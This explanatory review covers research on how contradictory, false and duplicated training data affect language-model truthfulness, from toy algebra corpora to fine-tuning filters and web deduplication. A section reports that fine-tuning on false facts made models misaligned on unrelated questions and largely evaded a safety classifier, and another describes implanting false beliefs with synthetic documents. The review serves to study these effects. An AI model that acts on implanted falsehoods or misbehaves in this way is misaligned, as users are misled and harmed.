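Konstantin Krestnikov tested this directly in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, which he revised heavily in November 2026. He trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems with worked solutions. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears with a correct solution and an incorrect one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15.

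The incorrect solutions contain two kinds of error. Random errors are arbitrary slips, such as an answer of 2x + 11. Coherent errors apply the same false rule to every problem of a given type. For example, the rule a(b + c) = ab + c turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5, which leads to a final answer of 2x + 5.

Krestnikov chose these conditions because of an idea about compression. A model has limited capacity, and it can save space by storing the rules of algebra once and using them on every problem. Random errors follow no rule, so the model would have to memorise each one separately. A false rule, however, takes up no more space than a true one. If models favour whatever compresses best, they should favour correct answers over random errors but not over answers that follow a false rule.

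### Why one wrong answer is a misleading comparison

The usual test compares the probability a model assigns to the correct answer with the probability it assigns to one wrong answer. This exaggerates the preference for the correct answer when many wrong answers are possible. Suppose a problem has eight possible wrong answers, which is about the average in one of Krestnikov's tests, and the model can't predict which will appear. If half the answers in the training data are correct, a model that only matches frequencies assigns 50% to the correct answer and 6.25% to each wrong one. The correct answer is then eight times as likely as any single wrong one, although the model is as likely to be wrong as right.

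Krestnikov's revised measure adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that his software could have generated:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong answers)

For the frequency-matching model, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 8 × 0.0625), or 0.5. The baseline is 50% however many wrong answers there are, because half of the solutions in the corpus are wrong. The choice of measure makes a large difference to the results for random errors:

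| Measure | Frequency matching with eight possible wrong answers | Krestnikov's model with 86 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| How often the correct answer beats one wrong answer | 100% | 87.4% |
| Correct answer's share against one wrong answer | 89% | 77.6% |
| Correct answer's share against all wrong answers | 50% | 59.0% |

The model therefore favours the correct answer, but only by 9 points. Using either of the first two measures with a 50% baseline would overstate the advantage three- to fourfold.

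When the false solutions followed a coherent rule, the correct answer's share was 48.8%, so the model did not favour the correct answer. The share was slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions are slightly shorter. Models tend to give shorter strings a higher probability, since it is the product of fewer token probabilities.

When the errors were random, smaller models assigned even less probability to the correct answer: 44.1% at 26 million parameters and 18.6% at 3.5 million. A model that hasn't learned algebra spreads its probability over many answers, most of them wrong, so these low figures don't mean that the models preferred falsehoods. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters assigned only 64.1% to the correct answer even when its training text contained no false answers.

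### How frequency changes the result

A model can still favour correct answers when random errors outnumber them. When Krestnikov gave each problem four solutions with random errors and one correct solution, the model assigned 36.1% of the probability to the correct one, compared with a baseline of 20%.

Coherent errors have a very different effect. Krestnikov varied their frequency with his smallest model and used the pairwise test, which is fair here because only one wrong answer is possible. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model favoured the false answer on 72% of problems. When 80% of the solutions followed it, the model favoured the false answer on 90% of problems.

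Random errors also do less damage when a model always gives its most probable token, because they split the probability among many wrong answers. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems this way, while models trained with a coherent rule solved 35.5%. Part of that gap would exist even if the models had no preference for the truth.

### When the model can predict the error

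Coherent and random errors differ in several ways, so Krestnikov ran another experiment to test whether predictability was the important difference. Every false answer to a multiplication problem equalled the correct product plus an offset from a table of ten. In one version, the last digit of one of the two numbers being multiplied determined the offset. If the table assigned an offset of 3 to the digit 7, for example, the false answer to 23 × 47 would be 1,084 instead of 1,081.

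A model can learn this pattern. The table below gives the correct answer's share of the probability for models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, tested on problems that were not in their training text:

| Training text | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One coherent rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
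| Errors predictable from one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| No false answers | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

When the error depended on two or three digits, which made it harder to predict, the share was between 47.6% and 49.2%. The share rose above 50% again when the error depended on all the numbers in a way the models failed to learn.

A share below 50% can still leave the correct answer more likely than the predictable false one. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer held about 65% of the probability when compared with the predictable false answer alone. This implies that, very roughly, the correct answer had 43% of the total probability, the predictable false answer 24%, and the other wrong answers the remaining third. The models may have moved towards the false system or only become less confident in the correct one, and Krestnikov can't tell which.

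### What perfect cleaning would achieve

The last row of the table shows the effect of perfect cleaning in this setting. With no false answers in training, the correct answer's share was 96–99%, more than 40 points higher than with random errors. The models' own tendency to favour the truth added only about 5 to 7 points. This strongly supports removing false answers when they can be identified.

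A developer who can't tell which answers are correct might instead keep one answer to each problem at random. That would remove the direct contradictions but leave half of the solutions wrong. Krestnikov's second corpus is similar. Each entry gives one solution, and half of the solutions are correct, though the same problem can appear more than once. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against random errors was 59.4% with this corpus and 59.0% with the main one, so direct contradiction made almost no difference when the proportion of falsehoods stayed the same.

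The match doesn't hold for smaller models. At 12 million parameters, the share was 57.6% with the second corpus and 31.6% with the main one. Removing direct contradictions may therefore help small models even when half of the remaining answers are false. But the two corpora also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence.

### What Krestnikov withdrew

The revised paper withdraws three claims from the first version. The most important was that a model's preference for the truth grows as the false system becomes more complex. Krestnikov had mixed up to ten false rules in one corpus and found that the correct answer won more pairwise comparisons as the number of rules increased. On the summed measure, the correct answer's share fell from 47.9% with one rule to 38.7% with ten. It had won more pairwise comparisons only because each extra rule divided the false probability into smaller pieces.

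He also withdrew the claim that coherent errors score below chance, which was an effect of solution length, and the claim that models of every size favour the truth. He now presents compression only as his motivation for the experiments, not as a cause he has measured. The finding about coherent rules also has an exception. In one experiment with differently constructed errors, the correct answer scored 55.6% against a single false rule, and it's unclear why.

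Some evidence suggests that cross-checks can expose a coherent error. When Krestnikov added steps that tied one calculation to another, models favoured the correct answer over one based on a false rule in 60–71% of pairs, depending on model size. But he didn't apply the summed measure to this experiment, so the result could be inflated like the earlier ones.

### From mathematics to ordinary facts

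Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger than his. His biggest models were also trained on less than half of their training corpus, and most results for models above a billion parameters come from two runs each.

The summed measure is hard to use outside mathematics because it requires a list of every possible wrong answer. Krestnikov tried it on Wikipedia paragraphs in which one name could be replaced by any of about 2,800 others. Even a model trained on the unaltered paragraphs gave the right name only 5.6% of the total, so the measure couldn't reveal a preference. It is easier to test consistent substitution, where a given name is always replaced with the same false one. Models favoured the true paragraph in only 46–49% of these pairs, so they didn't prefer the truth to a consistent falsehood in real text either.

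Truth probably also has an advantage in mathematics that it lacks for many facts, because correct solutions to different problems follow the same rules and so support each other. Apart from direct statements of a minor painter's birth year, almost nothing in a corpus helps a model predict that the painter was born in 1902 rather than 1904. If three forum posts give three different wrong years, the model will assign each a low probability, but nothing obvious would lead it to favour the right year beyond how often that year appears. That might change if the corpus also gave the painter's age at a dated exhibition.

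### Trust in agreement

A model might still favour one side because of how a document is written. An older study, *Formality is Favored* (2024), found preferences of this kind in LLaMA 2, a model from 2023. Li and colleagues invented 1,000 people and wrote ten short biographies of each, five in one style and five in another. The two styles disagreed about the person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. After fine-tuning the model on these biographies, the researchers measured how often it gave the version from one style a higher probability than the version from the other:

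| Styles compared | How often the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference for newspapers over novels was strongest for birth dates, at 80.1%, and weakest for employers, at 55.0%. The result was almost the same when the test sentences read like a novel, so the preference didn't depend on their style. In another family of models, larger versions preferred newspapers over social media more strongly.

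Li and colleagues suspected that the model had these preferences because it had learned which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the corpus, not because it had learned that newspapers are usually more reliable about real people than novels are. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of newspapers with invented names. For some of the people, they added plain biographies that supported one group more often than the other. They then checked which group the model favoured for other people, about whom each group had published one biography and the two conflicted.

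When the added biographies supported both groups equally, the model's preference was close to 50%. When they supported the first group nine times as often as the second, the model clearly favoured the first group, even for people with no supporting biographies. When every biography came from the same invented newspaper, the model also learned the subtler cue of whether to favour volume numbers below or above 1,000.

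Li and colleagues then used this method on the original preference for newspaper style. Equal support for newspapers and novels removed the preference. When nine out of ten supporting biographies agreed with the novels, the model came to favour the novels instead.

None of the people existed, so neither version of any biography was true, and the model can't have been detecting truth. The conditions differed only in how often each style agreed with other text. In a real corpus, agreement and truth often go together because many independent writers describe the same facts. But, as with truth discovery, a false claim can also have wide agreement when many pages copy one mistake.

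The fine-tuning corpus was small and artificial, and the researchers didn't test whether pretraining produces these preferences in the same way. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar result using random tags, though the effect was noticeable only in models with at least 1 billion parameters. Even then, the model partly absorbed statements with the unreliable tag while learning that they were wrong.

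### How a truth signal can arise

A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates the list at every layer. Other researchers have found that a simple formula applied to these numbers can often separate true statements from false ones. A model that has such a signal might use it to discount the false side of a contradiction.

Ravfogel and colleagues explain how the signal could develop without anyone labelling statements as true or false. In their toy corpus, falsehoods occur together, so detecting one helps a model predict what comes next.

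A model trained on a version of this corpus with 99% true sequences memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of text, but the signal appeared only after about 7,500. Memorisation has to come first, because the signal depends on the model comparing its input with the facts it has stored.

In the simplest version of the model, the comparison works by cancellation. Suppose the text says that Churchill's nationality was British. Reading "Churchill" adds the stored answer, "British", to the model's internal numbers, and reading "British" subtracts it. If the text said "French", the subtraction would not cancel the stored answer, leaving a large remainder. The model then rescales the whole list of numbers to a fixed size. A large remainder leaves the next prediction with a smaller share of the total, so the model becomes less confident about it.

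The signal therefore measures whether a statement matches the model's memory, and it can't correct a memory that is itself wrong.

A truth signal doesn't necessarily make the model's answers more truthful. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B statements about which languages people speak, and had it complete the last one. The correct answer was about 4.6 times as likely after two true statements as after two false ones. This fits the theory, because a model that expects falsehoods to occur together will tend to follow one with another. When the researchers shifted the model's internal numbers towards the pattern for true statements, the correct answer became more likely again.

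The signal may also be less general than early studies suggested. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that it appears in earlier layers for factual statements than for reasoning problems. It also varies with the difficulty of the task, and simply instructing the model to judge whether a statement is correct changes it considerably. A formula that identifies false statements about capital cities may therefore fail on false arithmetic.

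### Coherent falsehoods in a larger model

Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on false documents. The errors were coherent because all the documents about a claim described the same imagined world. The researchers tested 24 false claims this way, one at a time, and examined the model's behaviour and its internal numbers.

The model usually adopted plausible claims. After being taught that cakes bake at 450°F, it used that temperature when asked to write software for a smart oven. It defended such claims over several turns of debate against another model, and its internal representations of them often resembled those of facts it had learned normally.

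Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. One set of documents taught the model that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. The model's internal representations of claims like this also differed from those of ordinary knowledge.

This stage of training included no opposing documents, so it didn't present a contradiction with two equally common sides. Still, the result suggests that a model can partly discount a coherent falsehood that conflicts with a lot of other knowledge. A false law of gravity would conflict with thousands of other facts in a corpus, compared with very few for a painter's false birth year.

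### What is true and what sounds true

A model may also favour the side that sounds more plausible. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, using copies of Olmo 3 saved at different points in pretraining. Their prompts began with obvious examples, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then judged 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, and 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

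The models switched abruptly between judging what was true and judging what sounded true, sometimes from one saved copy to the next, rather than improving steadily. They also switched abruptly on other tests in which an easy pattern pointed to the wrong answer. On an arithmetic test, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout, so the model hadn't simply broken down.

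Wen and colleagues suggest that general methods and shallow patterns compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text may determine which the model uses. Larger models were right more often but could still switch between the two. The models had only been pretrained, and developers would train them further before release, so users may not see this switching. But it makes it risky to assume that enough pretraining will lead a model to favour the truth over a popular misconception.

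### Where two versions of a fact meet

If models had a general mechanism for settling contradictions, it might be visible inside them. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for such a mechanism in four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They continued training each model on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as which university they attended. They trained a comparison model on the same text without the second biography in each pair.

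The researchers then estimated what each model would have predicted if it had stopped at an earlier layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, confidence rose steadily in both versions of the model until about layer 40. After that, it rose almost to certainty in the comparison model but fell in the model trained on both biographies. The other three models showed the same pattern in their last few layers.

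When the biographies disagreed, the models gave the second version for about half of the people, as frequency matching would predict. They also gave the second version nearly half the time for a set of real facts, where it was a counterfactual the researchers had substituted for the original.

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that draw information from earlier tokens. Pham and colleagues could usually change a model's answer by strengthening the heads that supported the other version. This worked for 84–99% of the invented people, depending on the model, but for only 48–78% of the real facts. They found no common set of heads that resolved contradictions in general. The models seem to store the two versions separately and output whichever one the prompt activates more strongly.

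The search covered only attention heads, and a more sensitive method might find a shared mechanism. The contradictions also came from a short period of extra training, and the weaker results on real facts suggest that models may store contradictions from pretraining in a more complicated way.

### Which contradictions a model discounts

A model is best at discounting scattered errors about things it can work out from other text. If students post many different wrong answers to the same algebra problem, the model can favour the correct answer even when most of the posted answers are wrong, because each wrong answer gets only a small share of the probability and the rules of algebra support the correct one. Scattered errors about an isolated fact, such as a birth year, also split the probability, but this doesn't help a model that samples its answers, because the total probability of a wrong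 answer stays the same.

A model may also be less likely to learn a consistent falsehood that conflicts with much of its training data, such as a false law of gravity. It is much more likely to learn a plausible mistake that many pages repeat in the same form. Outdated facts probably pose the same problem, because old pages about the British head of state, for example, all agree. In an expert dispute, each side may have its own consistent set of claims, and a formal style won't distinguish them if both appear in scientific journals.

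Cleaning methods that rely on agreement also miss false claims that are common and consistent. Cleaning would add most to what models already do if it used evidence from outside the corpus, such as a baptism register, to remove these claims.

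## What happened when fine-tuning data were cleaned

A fine-tuning set may contain only a few thousand examples, so a developer can afford to have a strong model check every one. Doing the same for a pretraining corpus would be far too expensive. Fine-tuning is therefore the easiest place to test whether resolving contradictions helps.

### Deleting conflicting examples

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*. Across ten datasets, fine-tuned models still failed on an average of 15.3% of their own training examples. The researchers attribute 14.1% of these failures to conflicts within the data.

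To find the conflicts, they used software that scores how similar two examples are in meaning. When a pair scored above a threshold, OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether each example was correct. Their method deletes an example that GPT-4 judges wrong. If both are correct, it keeps them but puts them in separate groups, so the model never learns from both in the same batch (the set of examples used for one update of the weights). They tried this on question-answering data with four models and compared it with simply merging the datasets:

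| Model | Merged data | Deletion only | Grouping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 82.3% | 83.8% | 84.5% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-14B | 84.5% | 85.9% | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| LLaMA-7B | 81.8% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 84.3% |
| LLaMA-13B | 83.6% | 85.1% | 85.8% | 86.5% |

An appendix to the paper puts the gain at 1–5%, but the largest gain in these results is 2.9 percentage points.

Only the deletion step resolves contradictions. Two correct examples can't contradict each other, so grouping mostly deals with similar questions that have different right answers. Deletion alone added about 1.5 points, but combining it with grouping added only 0.4 to 0.7 over grouping alone. The paper is also inconsistent about which examples were deleted to get these results. Its appendix describes deleting only the wrong examples, while its main text suggests that every flagged example was deleted for the comparison,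 right or wrong.

Xue and colleagues didn't report how many examples they deleted, and they didn't compare their method with deleting the same number at random. They also didn't have GPT-4 check the examples that weren't similar to any others. If GPT-4 can recognise a wrong answer, a developer could have it check the whole dataset, and the search for conflicts might add nothing. The results modestly support deleting answers that a knowledgeable judge finds wrong, but they don't support deleting both sides of a conflict.

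### Earlier tests with mismatched inputs

Researchers had already studied a simpler problem in systems that turn a given input into text. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, used a dataset in which each input lists facts about a restaurant or café and each target is a description by a crowd worker. The workers often omitted or changed facts, and up to 40% of the examples had some mismatch. For example, one input placed a coffee shop called Cotto by the riverside, but a worker put it in the city centre.

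Dušek and colleagues left the descriptions unchanged and used a script to rewrite each input to match the facts in its description. Cotto's input, for example, now contained "city centre". They removed only the examples that overlapped with the test set, about 20% of the training descriptions.

They then measured the share of facts that a system omitted, added or got wrong. For a system that writes several candidate descriptions and picks the one that best fits the input, cleaning reduced this share from 4.27% to 0.12%. Without the picking step, it fell from 15.94% to 0.97%. A second system with a different design barely improved, from 31.5% to 29.4%. Cleaning nearly eliminated the first system's errors even though the script had made a mistake in 39 of 200 sampled examples. Most of the benefit came from correcting the inputs for facts that the workers had left out.

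In *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020) used an English dataset that paired the first sentence of each news article with its headline. Human judges found that only 70.3% of the headlines followed from that sentence. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the others and removed 29% of the English pairs and 51% of the pairs in a similar Japanese dataset. They then replaced the missing headlines with ones a model had generated.

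One person judged 109 headlines from each resulting system. The share judged truthful rose from 77.1% to 85.3% in English (nine more headlines) and from 89.9% to 92.7% in Japanese. The Japanese gain is only three headlines, so it could easily be chance.

Both studies measured faithfulness, or agreement with a given text, rather than knowledge of the world. Most of the headlines that Matsumaru and colleagues deleted were probably true. When judges read the whole English article, 92.8% of the headlines followed from it, because many reported something from a later paragraph. Deleting these headlines taught the model not to add details that its input didn't support. Similarly, if Cotto really stood by the river, the script replaced a true input with a false one, and a system that repeated the false location would still get a perfect score.

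Someone choosing examples to fine-tune a summarisation system should drop or correct summaries that don't match their source texts. They can do this without knowing whether either text is true. This cleaning wouldn't help with a question such as when a minor painter was born, where the model has no source text to follow.

### Conflict with what the model already knows

A fine-tuning example can also conflict with what the model learned in pretraining, and searching only the fine-tuning set can't detect this. Suppose the set gives the painter's birth year once, as 1904, but the model has learned 1902. The set is internally consistent, and the example wouldn't conflict with what the model had learned if that were also 1904.

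Xue and colleagues estimated how common such conflicts are by comparing 35,000 fine-tuning examples with related passages from OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. A GPT model classified 14.5% of the examples as conflicting with those passages and another 19.3% as containing information missing from them. Some conflicts arose because the corpus was out of date and the example was correct, as when an example named a new American president. A developer who removed every example that contradicted what the model had learned would therefore also remove corrections the model needed.

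Fine-tuning on new facts can cause problems even when those facts contradict nothing. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S a large set of questions, each many times, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on true answers, keeping the number of examples fixed and varying the share of unknown facts.

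The model learned the unknown facts slowly. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, dropping the unknown facts made almost no difference. If they continued until the model had learned every example, the unknown facts made it less truthful, even though every training answer was true. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on the test questions at the early stopping point and 25.8% at the end. Its accuracy on facts that the original model had reliably known fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

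Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a fitted line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned to answer. Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that weren't in the training set.

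Fine-tuning the model on facts that it sometimes got right gave a test accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts that it always got right. A developer who keeps only the examples that a model already answers perfectly therefore gives up some accuracy.

Changing the training method can also limit the damage from unknown facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer small models. When they trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. When they used only the known facts, it stayed at about 96%. They then kept the unknown facts but added a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier predictions. This reduced the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as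 well as without the penalty.

When new facts aren't needed, a developer can also restrict which weights change. Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers. The model learned the question format but almost none of the unknown facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on the known ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes adding a small number of familiar facts late in training as another alternative to filtering.

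Kaplan and colleagues also investigated what causes the forgetting. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When random codes replaced the city-like names, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. The forgetting seems to come from new names that resemble old ones, a resemblance that a search for contradictions wouldn't find.

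### Keeping only what the model can recall

These results suggest selecting examples by what the model knows as well as by what is true. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) filtered 3,468 volunteer-written conversations by what the model knew, without checking whether the claims in them were true. For each factual claim in an answer, a second model wrote five questions, and the researchers put each question to the original model twice. They kept the claim only if answers to at least two of the questions supported it and answers to no more than two contradicted it. About 79% of the factual claims met this test.

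They then fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on the original or the filtered answers, asked it for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The numbers of unsupported claims below follow from the percentages they report:

| | Original answers | Filtered answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Unsupported claims | about 9,000 | about 2,000 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |
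| Refusals | 4 | 252 |

The filtered model made far fewer false claims, but it also made half as many true ones, mainly because it refused to write about half of the people it was asked about. On a second test, which covered subjects such as computing and geography, the share of claims that were supported rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, with 55 refusals. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

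*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* compares filters more carefully. This 2025 study had models write their own training texts and then deleted claims in one of three ways: at random, when a reference document didn't support them, or when a simple formula applied to the model's internal numbers rated them as false. The researchers kept the number of claims in each text the same, because shorter answers tend to contain fewer errors. The table gives the share of correct claims after fine-tuning Mistral 7B:

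| Claims deleted | Biographies | Plot summaries | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Unsupported by the reference | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Rated false from the model's internal numbers | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

Removing unsupported claims added 15 to 20 points compared with random deletion. This is much stronger evidence that deleting falsehoods helps than the small gains in Xue and colleagues' experiment, although the removed claims didn't have to contradict anything else in the training set.

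Using the model's internal numbers helped further in these tests, but made almost no difference to plot summaries with Llama 2. The method also relied on outside evidence, because the researchers had fitted the formula using reference documents about other subjects. Mistral scored only 54.9% on biographies after training on text taken directly from the reference documents. That text was the most accurate of all, but much of it was probably unfamiliar to the model.

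Both kinds of filter can preserve a model's mistakes, just as rewriting a corpus with Grok could. The filters can stop fine-tuning from encouraging guesses, but they can't correct what the model learned in pretraining. To correct it, a developer has to keep some examples that the model gets wrong.

### Training on answers the model disbelieves

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training a model on large sets of wrong mathematics answers made it misaligned on unrelated questions. They also tested single facts, which are closer to an ordinary update.

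The experiment used 12 facts for which Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true version. Each fact had two training sets with the same questions and style, one stating the true outcome and the other a false one. Models trained on the true outcome gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at about the usual rate. Models trained on the false outcome often gave them more often, so the extra fine-tuning alone can't explain the increase.

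Models tended to become more misaligned when they still internally favoured the truth after training on a false fact. Across the facts, this remaining belief in the truth had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The researchers also made a version of each false dataset that described a world in which the false fact was true. Models believed this version more, and it caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

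Screening for harmful content would catch few of these examples. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false dataset, but it flagged most of those in datasets of dangerous medical and financial advice. A developer would have to check whether the examples are true.

The effect of true updates is less clear. If a model has learned that Andy Jassy runs Amazon Web Services, an example that names Matt Garman contradicts what it learned, just as a falsehood would. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that such updates carry the same risk, but they did not test events from after the model's training. For now, the sensible response is to keep true updates and check that the model treats them as true, not only that it repeats them.

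### How damage grows with the share of bad examples

Some bad examples do damage faster than others. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) fine-tuned 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on about 11,000 examples, corrupting the answers in 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them.

One version of the data swapped answers between questions, so that a customer's request for help might get the reply "Deep, resonant, and vibrant." In another, a language model wrote answers that had the right format but contradicted what the question asked for. The swapped answers are like random errors, while the contradictory ones are closer to coherent errors, since the model wrote them all under the same instruction to be wrong.

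Average accuracy fell gradually from about 80% to zero as the share of swapped answers rose to 100%. The models learned contradictory answers from a much smaller share of bad examples. Many mostly followed that pattern when only a quarter of the examples were bad, and accuracy then levelled off at about 25%. Larger models learned the pattern more readily, so using a more capable model didn't protect against it.

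*DATE-LM* (2025) reports a similar problem with individual facts. After fine-tuning on a mixture of true and corrupted facts, Llama 3.1 8B gave the corrupted answers much more often. Its accuracy on the true facts didn't improve, probably because it had already learned most of them in pretraining.

These results suggest that a developer with limited time should look first for errors with a common cause, such as a faulty data source or a model that generated many of the answers. Removing half of them may not be enough if the model can still learn the same pattern from the rest. Scattered mismatches are less urgent. Broken formatting can be even worse than false content, since reversing the letters in 25% of the answers reduced average accuracy almost to zero.

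The comparison has two weaknesses. Scaria and colleagues measured the damage against models that had received no extra fine-tuning, so part of the decline could come from fine-tuning itself. They also tested nothing between zero and 25%, where a dataset prepared with reasonable care would probably fall.

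## What filtering, deduplication and rewriting did in pretraining

No one seems to have published a test of whether a model pretrained on a corpus with factual contradictions removed is more truthful than one trained on an equal amount of uncleaned text. Developers clean pretraining data heavily, but they do it to remove copies, discard poor pages or improve the writing. These steps can change how often each side of a contradiction appears, so their results are useful indirect evidence.

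The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison model that Pham and colleagues trained without the second biography in each conflicting pair. However, it had less training text than the model trained on both biographies, and both models had already been through ordinary pretraining.

*SparseCL* (2024) did remove contradictions, but from a search system's document collection rather than training data. The researchers added passages that contradicted documents in the collection. Then, for each document they knew to be true, they deleted the three passages their software rated most likely to contradict it. This recovered more than 60% of the search performance lost to the added passages. A developer cleaning a web corpus has no such list of true documents.

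### How removing copies changes a contradiction

Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical texts. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. Near-duplicates made up 3% of the examples in C4, 14% in a news corpus and 0.4% in Wikipedia. Without deduplication, 1.9% of the tokens a model produced belonged to long passages copied from its training text. Deduplication reduced that share to 0.1–0.2%, and the model predicted new text about as well as before or better. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained on deduplicated text could still answer factual questions from memory.

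Removing copies also changes the balance between competing claims. In the example of the minor painter, seven documents give 1902 and three give 1904. If the seven are copies of one page and three people wrote the others independently, deduplication leaves one page giving 1902 and three giving 1904. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a compromise for an open model's training data, where a web page with duplicates appears three to ten times, depending on how many it had. Under its rules, seven copies would become five.

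| Treatment | Pages giving 1902 | Pages giving 1904 | True share if 1902 is right | True share if 1904 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 7 | 3 | 70% | 30% |
| One copy kept | 1 | 3 | 25% | 75% |
| Weighted as in *K2-V2* | 5 | 3 | 62.5% | 37.5% |

Deduplication therefore helps when websites have copied a mistake, as Dong and colleagues found with online bookstores, but does harm when they have copied a good source, such as a museum's biography. If the seven websites had reworded the page, deduplication would probably leave the split at seven to three.

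Sometimes deduplication resolves a contradiction by accident. A common method compares the five-word sequences in two documents. In one version, if s is the proportion of sequences they share, the chance that the software treats them as duplicates is:

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Two copies of a 100-word biography might differ only in the birth year. The year would appear in five of the 96 sequences in each copy, so the copies would share 91 of 101 distinct sequences and s would be about 0.90. The software would almost certainly treat them as duplicates and keep one at random.

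If all ten pages about the painter were versions of this biography, the surviving page would give 1902 with a probability of 70%. Over many such facts, a model that samples its answers would be right as often as before, but one that always gives its most probable answer would do worse. If the majority version is right for 70% of facts, the second model's accuracy would fall from 70% to 58%, because the random choice of page sometimes deletes a correct majority.

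Near-duplicates can also be true statements about different things. Lee and colleagues' software matched two Wikipedia pages listing the winners of different Hum Awards, which are Pakistani television prizes. Deleting either page could remove facts that appear nowhere else in the corpus.

Another method deletes repeated passages and keeps the rest of each document. Lee and colleagues warn that when many documents repeat the same attribution, this could delete the attribution but keep the claim. Two compatible reports of what different sources believe could then become contradictory claims.

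### Why deduplicating the whole web did little

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of removing duplicates from 96 Common Crawl snapshots of the web. Removing them across all the snapshots, starting with the newest, reduced 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. A model trained on 350 billion of those tokens scored little better than one trained on the same amount of text with the duplicates left in. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot kept 20 trillion tokens and gave better scores.

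To find out why, the researchers looked at a 2013 snapshot. Deduplicating across snapshots had removed 90% of its text, and a model trained on the removed text did better than one trained on the remaining 10%, which contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Good pages probably tend to stay online and appear in many snapshots, so removing everything that reappeared later left mostly poor ones.

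Deduplicating within each snapshot scored better, but it may also leave more outdated claims in the corpus. Suppose a company page appears in 20 snapshots. The first 16 name Andy Jassy as chief executive, and the last four name Matt Garman. If the rest of the page never changed, deduplicating across snapshots from the newest backwards should keep only a version that names Garman. Deduplicating within each snapshot keeps all 20 versions, 16 of which name Jassy. Penedo and colleagues' tests wouldn't reveal this problem, because they averaged eight benchmarks of common sense, school science and general knowledge.

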